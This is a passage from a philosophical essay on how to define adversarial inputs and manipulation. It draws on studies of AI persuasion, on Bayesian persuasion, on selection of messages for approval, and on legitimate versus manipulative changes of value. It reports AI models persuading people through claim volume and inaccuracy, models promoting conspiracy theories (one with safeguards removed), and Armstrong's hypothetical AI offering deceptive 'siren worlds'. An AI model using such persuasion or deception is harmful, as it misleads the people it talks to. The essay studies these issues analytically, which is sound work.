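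The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. An earlier paper by the same researchers, from 2025, also found that the number of claims predicts persuasion.

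This is good evidence that quantity matters, but slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think of objections, which might explain part of the change.

The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the number of all claims did. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

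The AI's advantage extended to raising money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI that focused on what a donation achieves increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. But fading doesn't show that the original persuasion was illegitimate, since people also forget good reasons.

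El-Sayed and colleagues don't list making many claims as a technique either, and it isn't obvious whether they should. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but their data don't show which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case, so that people who hear more true claims have more reason to agree. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If each claim adds to the case and the claims are true, this is rational persuasion. If people are only counting arguments, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as manipulation. The same message could persuade different readers in either way, so we can't tell from the text alone whether it is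 manipulative.

### Honest warnings and suspicious novels

Defining adversarial inputs by technique does help with the flawed plan. A rule against misrepresenting information can separate the author who buried a cost overrun in an appendix from those who made honest arithmetic mistakes, which the committee's regrets could not do. The accounts of manipulation can also cover inputs that a list of techniques would miss. The trigger phrase clearly bypasses reason, but nobody would have thought to list its three words as a technique.

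Unwelcome truths are harder to classify by technique. Suppose a geologist learns that the slope above a village will probably collapse in the next heavy rain, while the mayor insists that it is safe. To get people out, the geologist has to frighten them, hurry them and make them doubt the mayor. El-Sayed and colleagues list the stimulation of negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, and the geologist is using it. Under Akbulut's narrower definitions, the fear and urgency would not count as manipulation, because the danger is real. But the one for making people doubt those around them has no such exception, so the warning about the mayor would still count.

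Adding the word "unjustified" to every entry on the list would let the geologist's warning pass, but only if the rater knew that the slope was dangerous. The addition helps even less with values. Suppose a campaigner makes people feel guilty about eating meat. Whether the guilt is unjustified depends on whether eating meat is wrong, which is what the campaigner and the audience disagree about.

The novel that turns altruists into egoists raises the opposite difficulty, because its techniques are ordinary. Most novels win the reader's sympathy for someone, stir emotions and leave a great deal out. A list of suspect techniques would flag nearly all novels if it were strict and none if it were lenient. A novel that turned egoists into altruists could also use the same methods. An altruist who objects only to the first novel is therefore objecting to the values readers end up with, and a definition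 based on technique doesn't support that objection.

The entry for cherry-picking would apply to the selected brief if the brief left out important facts. But suppose it includes every important fact, makes no appeal to fear or guilt, and is no longer than necessary. Another sender might have written the same brief at the first attempt, without testing it on anyone. Someone who checks only the text for techniques has to judge both briefs the same way.

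## Definitions by how the message was selected

A definition based on selection can separate a brief that its sender tested on readers from an identical one written at the first attempt. It counts the tested brief as an exploit and the untested one as an honest argument. On this view, x is an exploit if

J(x, c) = approve, and x reached the judge because it wins approval, not because of the reasons it gives.

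The same words can therefore be an exploit from one source and not from another. Selection pressure is the degree to which someone or something chose a message from many candidates because it wins approval. Testing a thousand versions of a letter applies much more selection pressure than rewriting it once.

A message can be selected for its effect without anyone intending the result. A company that adjusts a chatbot to keep people talking is selecting replies by their effect, even if no employee reads them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

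The definition misses exploits that nobody selected. If a child says the trigger phrase by chance, the judge will still approve whatever comes next. Selection therefore can't be the only thing that makes an input an exploit, though it may explain what is wrong with inputs whose text looks innocent.

### Convicting 60 people when 30 are guilty

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a sender can gain by choosing what evidence to produce. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

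With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A thorough investigation would reveal who was guilty, and the judge would convict 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
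|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge concludes that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. Little depends on this assumption, because the judge would strictly prefer to convict if the investigation accused slightly fewer innocent people. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

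The prosecutor can't make the judge think defendants guiltier on average. Whatever the design of the investigation, a rational judge's average belief stays where it started:

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

But the judge convicts only when the believed probability of guilt reaches one half, so the prosecutor designs the investigation to bring it to exactly that level as often as possible. The investigation doesn't help the judge, who gets 70 cases out of 100 right with it (30 convictions and 40 acquittals) and would have got 70 right by acquitting everyone.

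Under the selection definition, this evidence is an exploit because the prosecutor designed it for its effect. Yet the judge believes what the evidence supports, and already knows everything that an explanation of the verdict could reveal. The prosecutor has exploited the judge's rule for turning beliefs into verdicts, not an error in the beliefs. A judge could respond by requiring a higher probability of guilt to convict. The largest share of defendants that a prosecutor can get convicted is the share who are guilty divided by the probability the judge requires. If 30% are guilty and the judge requires 90%, that is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third. But the judge will then also acquit some guilty people when an honest investigation leaves a little doubt.

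A judge who didn't know about the design would overestimate the chance of guilt. Suppose the judge thinks the tests give a guilty result for only 3 of the 70 innocent defendants. After a guilty result, the judge would put the chance of guilt at 30 in 33, or 91%, when the true chance is 50%. The selected brief is usually closer to this case, because its sender doesn't mention the other drafts.

The sender can keep this advantage even when free to withhold results. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender investigates in private and then chooses which verifiable results to disclose. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run, so can't be sure of having seen every result. Under general conditions, the sender still does as well as the prosecutor who must report everything.

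### The best of a thousand drafts

A simple model shows what happens when a sender keeps only the most popular draft. Suppose a judge's approval of a draft is the sum of its merit, meaning the strength of its reasons, and an irrelevant appeal, such as a pleasant rhythm. Both vary between drafts according to independent normal distributions with an average of 0. Merit has a standard deviation of 1, and appeal has a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of approval is then

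√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's expected approval is 3.24 × 2.24, or about 7.2. Merit accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance in approval, so on average it contributes one-fifth of the winner's score, or about 1.4, and appeal contributes the other 5.8.

| Number of drafts | Winner's expected approval | From merit | From appeal |
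|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 |

Selecting for approval has improved the brief. Its merit of 1.4 beats more than 90% of the drafts, although selecting for merit alone would have produced 3.2 on average. The harm is that the judge treats approval as a measure of merit and so overrates the winner by 5.8 points on average. A judge who knew the two standard deviations could correct for this by dividing the approval by five, but people rarely know how much of their approval comes from things that shouldn't count.

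Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did something similar with AI in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a system to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source chatbots, this moved people's political opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale. With commercial chatbots, the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were more alike. In the model above, selection achieves little when the candidates hardly vary.

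But merit and appeal may be related, although the model treats them as independent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that where their training and prompting methods made chatbots more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. If selecting for approval tends to pick out false claims, the winning draft could have less merit than an average one.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, described an extreme case in which an evil AI can act only by designing possible future worlds and showing them to us. If we approve of one, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI will offer a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details too complex for us to examine. Inspecting this world might even feel like moral progress, because it would look strange at first, but as we looked closer, every doubt would lead to a satisfying new insight into what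 matters in life.

Armstrong then considers a case without an AI. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them, so a search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes our inspection could find one. There may be far more good worlds than siren worlds, since being happy is simpler than faking happiness and hiding misery. But the search might still select what Armstrong calls a "marketing world", where everything serves to impress the inspector, though it need not contain any hidden evil. People in a good world don't spend their days proving to an observer that they are happy, so a world full of puppets who do nothing else could score higher than a good world.

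In the drafts model, more searching always increases the winner's expected merit, but marketing worlds can be worse than average because effort spent making a world look good can't be used to make it good. Suppose a world's designer has 100 units of effort. Each unit spent on people's happiness adds 1 to their happiness and 1 to the inspector's score, while each unit spent on display adds 3 to the score and nothing to happiness. The designer gets the highest score, 300, by spending all 100 units on display, which leaves the world with no happiness.

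Armstrong suggests searching less hard. We could choose at random among the worlds that seem acceptable, or consider only the outcomes of, say, 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. This probably avoids marketing worlds, which are rare, but if we search too few worlds, we may not find a good one.

The flawed plan could arise in the same way, without a dishonest author. Suppose a consultant has software that generates a thousand railway plans, and submits the one that scores as the best value under the committee's rules. A plan that accidentally leaves out the cost of a bridge looks cheaper than it is, so it is more likely to be submitted. Nobody planted the error, but selecting by score made the committee more likely to receive a plan with an error it couldn't see.

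### Not caring whether the reasons are good

Some philosophers treat a similar idea as central to manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, starts from Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator judges reasons by how well they work, not by how good they are. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that good reasons often work better than bad ones, so someone who cares only about results will often use good ones.

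Gorin thinks people can manipulate an audience even if everything they recommend is right, and gives two examples. In the first, a person plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To gain your trust, they spend the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. In the second, a presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which most voters oppose, so the candidate adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well.

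Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a way of influencing them without caring whether it reveals that person's reasons for doing so. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces the term "carelessness" with "indifference" for this attitude, because manipulators may plan carefully. On Klenk's account, people don't have to care about each other's goals to avoid manipulation. For example, a marketer who puts up a poster explaining a medicine's actual benefits need not care about the lives of everyone who passes it.

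This account explains why a teacher who tries ten explanations and keeps the one that works isn't exploiting the class. The teacher wants the students to see why the answer is right, and would drop an explanation that made them repeat it without understanding. The geologist who wants to evacuate a village below an unstable slope is a harder case. If the geologist tests ten warnings and uses the one that gets the most people to leave, whether or not it helps them understand the danger, the account implies that the geologist is manipulating them. Klenk can accept this, because the account allows that manipulation is sometimes permissible. But if an exploit has to be illegitimate, the geologist's indifference to reasons isn't enough to make the warning an exploit.

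It is also unclear how to apply the idea to an AI system, which may not care about anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests looking at the function of a means of influence. If a feature's function is to hold people's attention and not to reveal reasons, it can count as manipulation even without any intention.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four parts, and ask how researchers could measure each.

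- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs or preferences, to its reward. A program that recommends posts, for example, may earn more if its users become easier to please.
- **Intent.** A system may never learn to act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues count an effect as intended if the system's behaviour results from something like planning for it. One test is whether the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its goal better. Another is whether it adapts when its influence on people starts to work differently. The first test requires knowing what the system expects, which is often hard to find out.
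- **Covertness.** This is how far people are unaware of the way a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but the question may itself prompt people to say that they noticed something.
- **Harm.** One approach compares people with how they would have changed without the system. But someone has to decide what "without the system" means (another company's recommendations, posts in order of date, or no platform at all), and whether a given change in political views is harmful.

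The selection definition is mainly about incentives and, where a system plans, intent. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, nor is it necessary, since a system could manipulate someone by chance. They also warn against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. For example, a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if their beliefs didn't change. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, but Klenk's examples of open manipulation count against this.

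### Could the same process have convinced the judge of the opposite?

The symmetry test is whether the process that produced a message could have convinced the judge of the opposite just as easily. It distinguishes the geologist and the mathematics program, whose messages depended on the facts, from the sender of the selected brief. The geologist would not have warned anyone if the slope had been safe, but a public relations firm that tests messages for whoever pays could have persuaded the village that the slope was dangerous or that it was safe.

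The idea comes from Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), which calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, in ideal conditions, it works better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for either side, and Alexander thinks documentaries do too. If supporters and opponents of Brexit each hire good film-makers, the two films will probably be equally convincing whatever the facts are.

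If a process is as likely to convince the judge of a false claim as of a true one, the judge's approval is no evidence for the claim, just as Alexander's conviction was no evidence for the cranks' theories. A process fails the test only if these two probabilities are equal or nearly equal. If the test ruled out every process that could be used to argue for a false claim, nearly every form of argument would fail.

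Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to running this test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

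| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant. The later models differed, but the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

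Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made the process much less symmetric. It did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those conversations it often argued against the theory once it began to present accurate information. When it did promote a theory, it was less persuasive than before. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was told to promote, although it was explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

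But accurate statements can still mislead. Belief in the theories rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of accuracy-constrained conversations with the highest fact-check scores. Costello and colleagues think the model raised belief by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. The selected brief could mislead in the same way.

Arguments for and against the theories were roughly equally persuasive, but the averages also hide some advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims made in favour of a theory, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, correcting the conversations against the theories did not undo their effect.

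Everyone in these experiments began undecided, so the results may not apply to people with firm views or good evidence. Testing a process also doesn't show whether a particular message is sound. Still, a judge who finds an AI's case convincing can ask the same AI to make the opposite case to someone similar. If that person ends up equally convinced, it suggests that the AI can persuade people of either answer, and that the judge's own conviction is weaker evidence than it seemed.

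### Is it a fallacy to judge a message by its source?

A critic could say that the selection definition rests on the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The critic would argue that two briefs with the same words contain the same reasons, so it should make no difference who chose them.

The same words can be stronger evidence from one source than from another. Suppose a company truthfully reports a study in which at least eight of ten patients improved after taking a drug. Each patient has a 50% chance of improving if the drug does nothing and an 80% chance if it works. A study would produce such a result about 5.5% of the time if the drug is useless and 68% of the time if it works, so the report should multiply a reader's odds that the drug works by about 12. But suppose the company ran twenty of these studies and reported only the best. The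 chance that at least one gives such a result is about 68% even if the drug is useless, and almost 100% if it works, so the same true report should multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

In the drafts model, the judge could correct for appeal without knowing how many drafts there were. Here the number of studies matters because all twenty are about the same drug, so the ones the company left out are evidence too. Once the reader has seen all twenty, it no longer matters why the company preferred one of them.

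A message's origin therefore matters until the judge can check the content independently. Until then, the judge is relying partly on the sender, so how the sender chose the message is relevant to how much the judge should rely on it. Once the judge can check the content, it would be a fallacy to hold the message's origin against it.

But checking each statement may not be enough. Alexander relays an account that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, so that people would focus on those. A reader could have confirmed every finding and still had a false idea of what was making people ill. To check the case independently, the reader would also have had to look for what it left out.

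### A valid proof chosen because it persuades

Suppose a program generates a thousand arguments for a mathematical claim and shows mathematicians the one they are most likely to accept. The program doesn't check whether the arguments are valid, but the one it selects happens to be a valid proof. This proof is an exploit under the selection definition, because the program chose it for its effect. That is hard to accept, since a valid proof is as good a reason as anyone could have to believe its conclusion.

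Klenk discusses a related case in which someone can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by giving him written proofs. Klenk thinks someone could still manipulate him, because a person can use good reasons for bad ends. That may be right about the sender, but it doesn't follow that Spock is wrong to accept the proofs or that his approval is illegitimate.

The symmetry test gives a better answer, because it depends on how the mathematicians read the proof. If they go by how convincing it feels, the same program might have found an equally convincing fallacy for the opposite claim. Their approval is then weak evidence, even though the proof is valid. If they have it checked in Lean, the program could not have succeeded with the opposite claim, because Lean would have rejected every supposed proof of it. The check makes the whole process asymmetric, however the program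 found its candidates. We can therefore repair the definition by adding a condition:

An input x is adversarial if the judge approves it (J(x, c) = approve), it reached the judge because it wins approval, and the judge has not checked it in a way that would have exposed a bad argument.

With this condition, the valid proof no longer counts as an exploit once the mathematicians have checked it, nor does the selected brief once the judge has read the evidence its sender left out. The definition still doesn't cover an accidental trigger phrase, because nobody selected it.

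A search can also affect which assumptions a valid proof starts from. A railway's promoters could try ten thousand sets of assumptions about fares and passengers until they found one that implies the line will pay for itself. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows, but a town deciding whether to build the line would still need to ask how many other sets the promoters had tried.

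## Changes of value: conversion, moral argument and manipulation

The railway's promoters picked assumptions about fares and passengers that suited them, but ticket sales would eventually show how wrong they were. Suppose the promoters had instead persuaded the town to value speed more than quiet. No sales figures could show that this was a mistake, and the townspeople would judge the campaign using the values it had changed.

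A small calculation shows how someone can disagree with their earlier self without either of them making an error. Let w be the weight a person gives to strangers' well-being compared with their own. A donation costs the donor 10 units of well-being and gives strangers 50, so the donor values it at

50w − 10.

An altruist with w = 1 values the donation at 40, and an egoist with w = 0 values it at −10. Suppose the novel turns the altruist into the egoist, who then keeps the money. The change loses 40 in value by the altruist's standard and gains 10 by the egoist's. Both figures are correct, and the reader's view of what the money would have done for strangers never changed. By contrast, when someone changes their mind about whether a bridge is safe, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which, because the person wanted to be right about the same bridge both times.

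### Insight or mind-hacking?

Alongside the novel, Carlsmith describes a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind as those that come with travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who now cares about other things more than pleasure learns that the machine would change their mind too. It might give them an addiction they would be glad to have, or show them how good these experiences really are.

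Predicting that someone's values will change doesn't tell us whether the change is legitimate or the result of manipulation. Christiano argued that people who know they will evaluate an argument correctly and then believe X can believe X now. An altruist who knows that a novel would make them an egoist can't reason this way without first deciding whether egoism is a correct response to the novel.

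It may be a sign of mind-hacking if the method would have worked for any message. This criterion is close to the symmetry test. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that chatbots can move people's moral views in opposite directions.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences, then judged them again. People became more inclined towards the kind of reasoning their chatbot used. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how inclined they were to follow rules and by 0.98 in how inclined they were to weigh consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, although some people may have remembered their answers, since the dilemmas were the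 same each time. Neither chatbot significantly changed the inclination it didn't promote, so people may have noticed a kind of reason they had neglected without giving up the other kind.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then argued with each person for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for severity about acts they had rated below 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for severity. Both changes were still present two weeks later. But people who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one the next time, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Teng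 and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Their comparison conversations do little to rule it out, because the ratings in those started near the middle of the scale.

Carlsmith doesn't think a method is illegitimate just because it would work for any message. Most people love their home town and would have loved a different one had they grown up there, but few would call this mind-hacking. The usual objection to a method that can convince people of anything is that its results don't depend on the truth, but this objection doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about value.

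The home-town example is less troubling than it looks, because loving Leeds doesn't put someone in disagreement with a person who loves Lisbon. An egoist and an altruist usually do disagree, so learning that the same method could have produced either view gives them more reason to worry.

Carlsmith's other objection is harder to answer. Some messages may persuade people only because of their content, and the novel seems to be one of these, since its readers would not have become egoists by reading an unrelated book. The novel therefore passes the test, but we still don't know whether it offers insight or hacks the mind.

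### Choosing to become someone else

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says that you have to be a vampire to understand why it is worthwhile, and that you will be very happy. Paul calls such a change a transformative experience. It teaches people what something is like, which they can't learn any other way, and changes what they care about. Having a first child or joining the army can do the same. People who try to decide by imagining their future lives don't know what those lives will be like or what they will want by then.

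Other philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports one suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling teaches someone a lot about being a parent. But even with a perfect preview, the chooser would have no obvious way to decide between their present and future preferences. The vampires' enthusiasm for their new lives doesn't help much, because the transformation itself may have caused it.

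Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find a similar problem in law and policy, where officials may want to judge a choice by whether it makes people better off in their own opinion. For a transformative choice, people may be happy with whichever option they take, so this criterion doesn't pick out one answer.

Paul does not define an exploit, but a change can't be one merely because it is transformative, since having a first child is transformative and doesn't exploit the parents. A natural extension of Paul's account would imply that it is objectionable for a recruiter to use the testimony of happy vampires to make the choice to become a vampire look better informed than it is.

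People also set out to change their own values, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Someone may find jazz dull but suspect it contains something valuable, and keep going to concerts in the hope of hearing what other people hear. They act on a value they can't yet fully appreciate. On this approach, an exploit might be a change that takes over someone's aspiration and redirects it, as when a music club turns out to be recruiting for a sect. But not every legitimate change requires aspiration, because a soldier can unexpectedly come to pity the enemy without having aspired to it or been tricked into it.

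Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, judges whether a change of value is legitimate by how it came about, whatever the new value is. In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel goes to concerts by choice and could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation program keeps suggesting. Ammann proposes self-determination as the standard, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the change. By this standard, Elsa's change is an exploit, Daniel's is not, and Finley's is in between.

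Ammann offers this as a starting point and accepts that it has a drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could still back out. It may also forbid too much. A heavy drinker who asks a clinic to lock its doors for a month gives up the ability to stop treatment, but few people would call this an exploit.

### What students bought for lunch

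Eric Schwitzgebel, who also ran the experiments on philosophers and runaway boxcars, tested with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer whether ordinary moral argument changes what people do. They taught students about the ethics of eating meat. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

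For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, and discussed it in class for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers examined 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the share was 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and still 52% in the other. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

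Something other than the argument could have caused the difference. Students in the meat classes had a link to a film with footage from factory farms, and all their teachers were vegetarians. In a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer showed the film to about half of 730 students and used mostly non-vegetarian teachers. The table gives the share of all food purchases that contained meat.

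| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, film and discussion | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Reading and discussion only | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Not in the classes | 30.7% | 30.4% |

Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and rose about as much without the film as with it. Purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teacher was a vegetarian. The fall in purchases without the film was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught. The evidence that reading and discussion alone changed students' stated views is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed what students ate.

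Classmates may also have influenced one another. At the end of each class, students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one class 5% did so, and in another 79%. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The change may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of economics students who learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur concluded in a meta-analysis that no method of getting people to eat fewer animal products is well validated. *Can we do useful meta analysis*, a post about two reviews of the meta-analysis, points to important limitations in it.

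We also don't know whether the students' values changed. Most of them presumably disliked cruelty already, so Rachels's article may have led them to apply an old value to facts they had ignored. Others may have started to care about animals for the first time. We can't tell from the receipts which happened. Teachers raised considerations on both sides in the discussions, but neither experiment included a group that read only a defence of eating meat, so we don't know whether that would have moved students as far the other way.

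### A novel, a conversion and an abolitionist

The students could hear objections and keep eating as before, so the classes look legitimate by Ammann's standard. Three other changes of value test that standard and its rivals.

The novel is one case, and the conversion of Saul is another. Saul persecuted Christians until, according to the New Testament, a vision on the road to Damascus turned him into the Apostle Paul. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) lists his conversion as a plausible example of a transformative experience, along with Augustine's moral and spiritual change after the death of a close friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Saul's conversion changed how he lived as well as what he believed. The third case is an imaginary slaveholder who reads accounts by people who escaped from slavery, argues about them with his neighbours for two years, and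 frees everyone he had enslaved.

| Criterion | The novel | Saul | The slaveholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity with earlier reasons | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Freedom to leave and hear objections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval both before and after | No | No | Probably not |
| Survives contact with people who went the other way | Unknown | Apparently | Yes |

**Continuity.** A new value may seem legitimate if it grows out of reasons the person already accepted. The slaveholder already thought it cruel to take a child from its parents, and came to see that this applied to the families he had separated. But almost any change looks continuous if we describe the old value broadly enough. Saul's change looks abrupt, yet we could say that he had always wanted to serve God and only changed his mind about how.

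Many small changes in value can also add up to a large one. Suppose each chapter of the novel reduces w, the reader's concern for strangers, by 5%. After 32 chapters, w has fallen from 1 to 0.95³², or about 0.19, and the reader no longer thinks the donation is worth making. But gradual change isn't always suspicious. Two people who meet for coffee, later have dinner, and then spend decades together may also end up with values that neither could have imagined at the start.

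**Freedom to leave and hear objections.** This criterion distinguishes someone who converts after a year of visiting a church from someone who converts in a locked compound, and we don't need to know which religion is true to apply it. The slaveholder heard objections from nearly everyone around him. Saul could not walk away from his vision, but a Christian would hardly call it an exploit. The novel meets the criterion because a reader can put it down at any page and look up hostile reviews. But readers who are becoming egoists may stop wanting to, so this freedom protects them mainly in the early chapters.

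**Approval before and after.** Requiring a person to approve of a change both before and after it happens would protect the altruist, who would object to the novel in advance. But it would also rule out the slaveholder's conversion to abolitionism, since he would probably have refused to read the books if he had been told they would lead him to free the people he had enslaved. And it would allow the change in Mele's example of Chuck, who worked to get rid of his guilt about torturing animals, because Chuck wanted the change and was pleased with the result.

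We could require only that the person approve the method in advance. The slaveholder might have agreed that listening to people who have lived in slavery is a fair way to learn about it. The altruist might agree that novels are a fair way to learn about life, so the novel would also meet this weaker requirement.

A new egoist could talk to someone who read the novel and remained an altruist, or to someone who became an egoist and later gave it up. If the egoism disappears within a week, it probably depended on having heard only one side. In an experiment like the one by Lyu and colleagues, researchers could test this by pairing people who had talked to different chatbots and measuring their inclinations again after they had talked to each other.

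Surviving such contact shows that a value is sturdy, but not that it is legitimate. A fanatic's values might survive it better than those of an abolitionist whose neighbours had all heard the same arguments and kept their slaves. And when a change is irreversible, like becoming a vampire, some of the most useful witnesses don't exist, because nobody has undergone the change and then reversed it.

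These criteria therefore give little help to an altruist who wants to condemn the novel and praise the slaveholder's change of heart. Both changes meet the freedom criterion and fail the one that requires approval before and after. The continuity and contact criteria might distinguish them, but only if we knew more about how the novel's readers came to change.

### Is there anything to exploit besides mistakes?

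Perhaps the important difference is that the slaveholder learned facts. Defenders of slavery made many factual claims, such as that enslaved people were content, and he learned from the accounts he read that these were false. On this view, every exploit works through a factual or logical mistake. If the novel contains no such mistake and causes none, an altruist may regret its effect on readers, but it isn't an exploit of their judgment. The commenter who asked Dai how a value system could be wrong by its own standard was reasoning in a similar way.

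One advantage of the view is that it requires a critic to find a false statement or a bad inference before making an accusation. Another is that it covers many apparent exploits of value. For example, sects often lie to recruits about what membership involves, and users of the bliss machine may mistake how badly they want to go back for how good it was.

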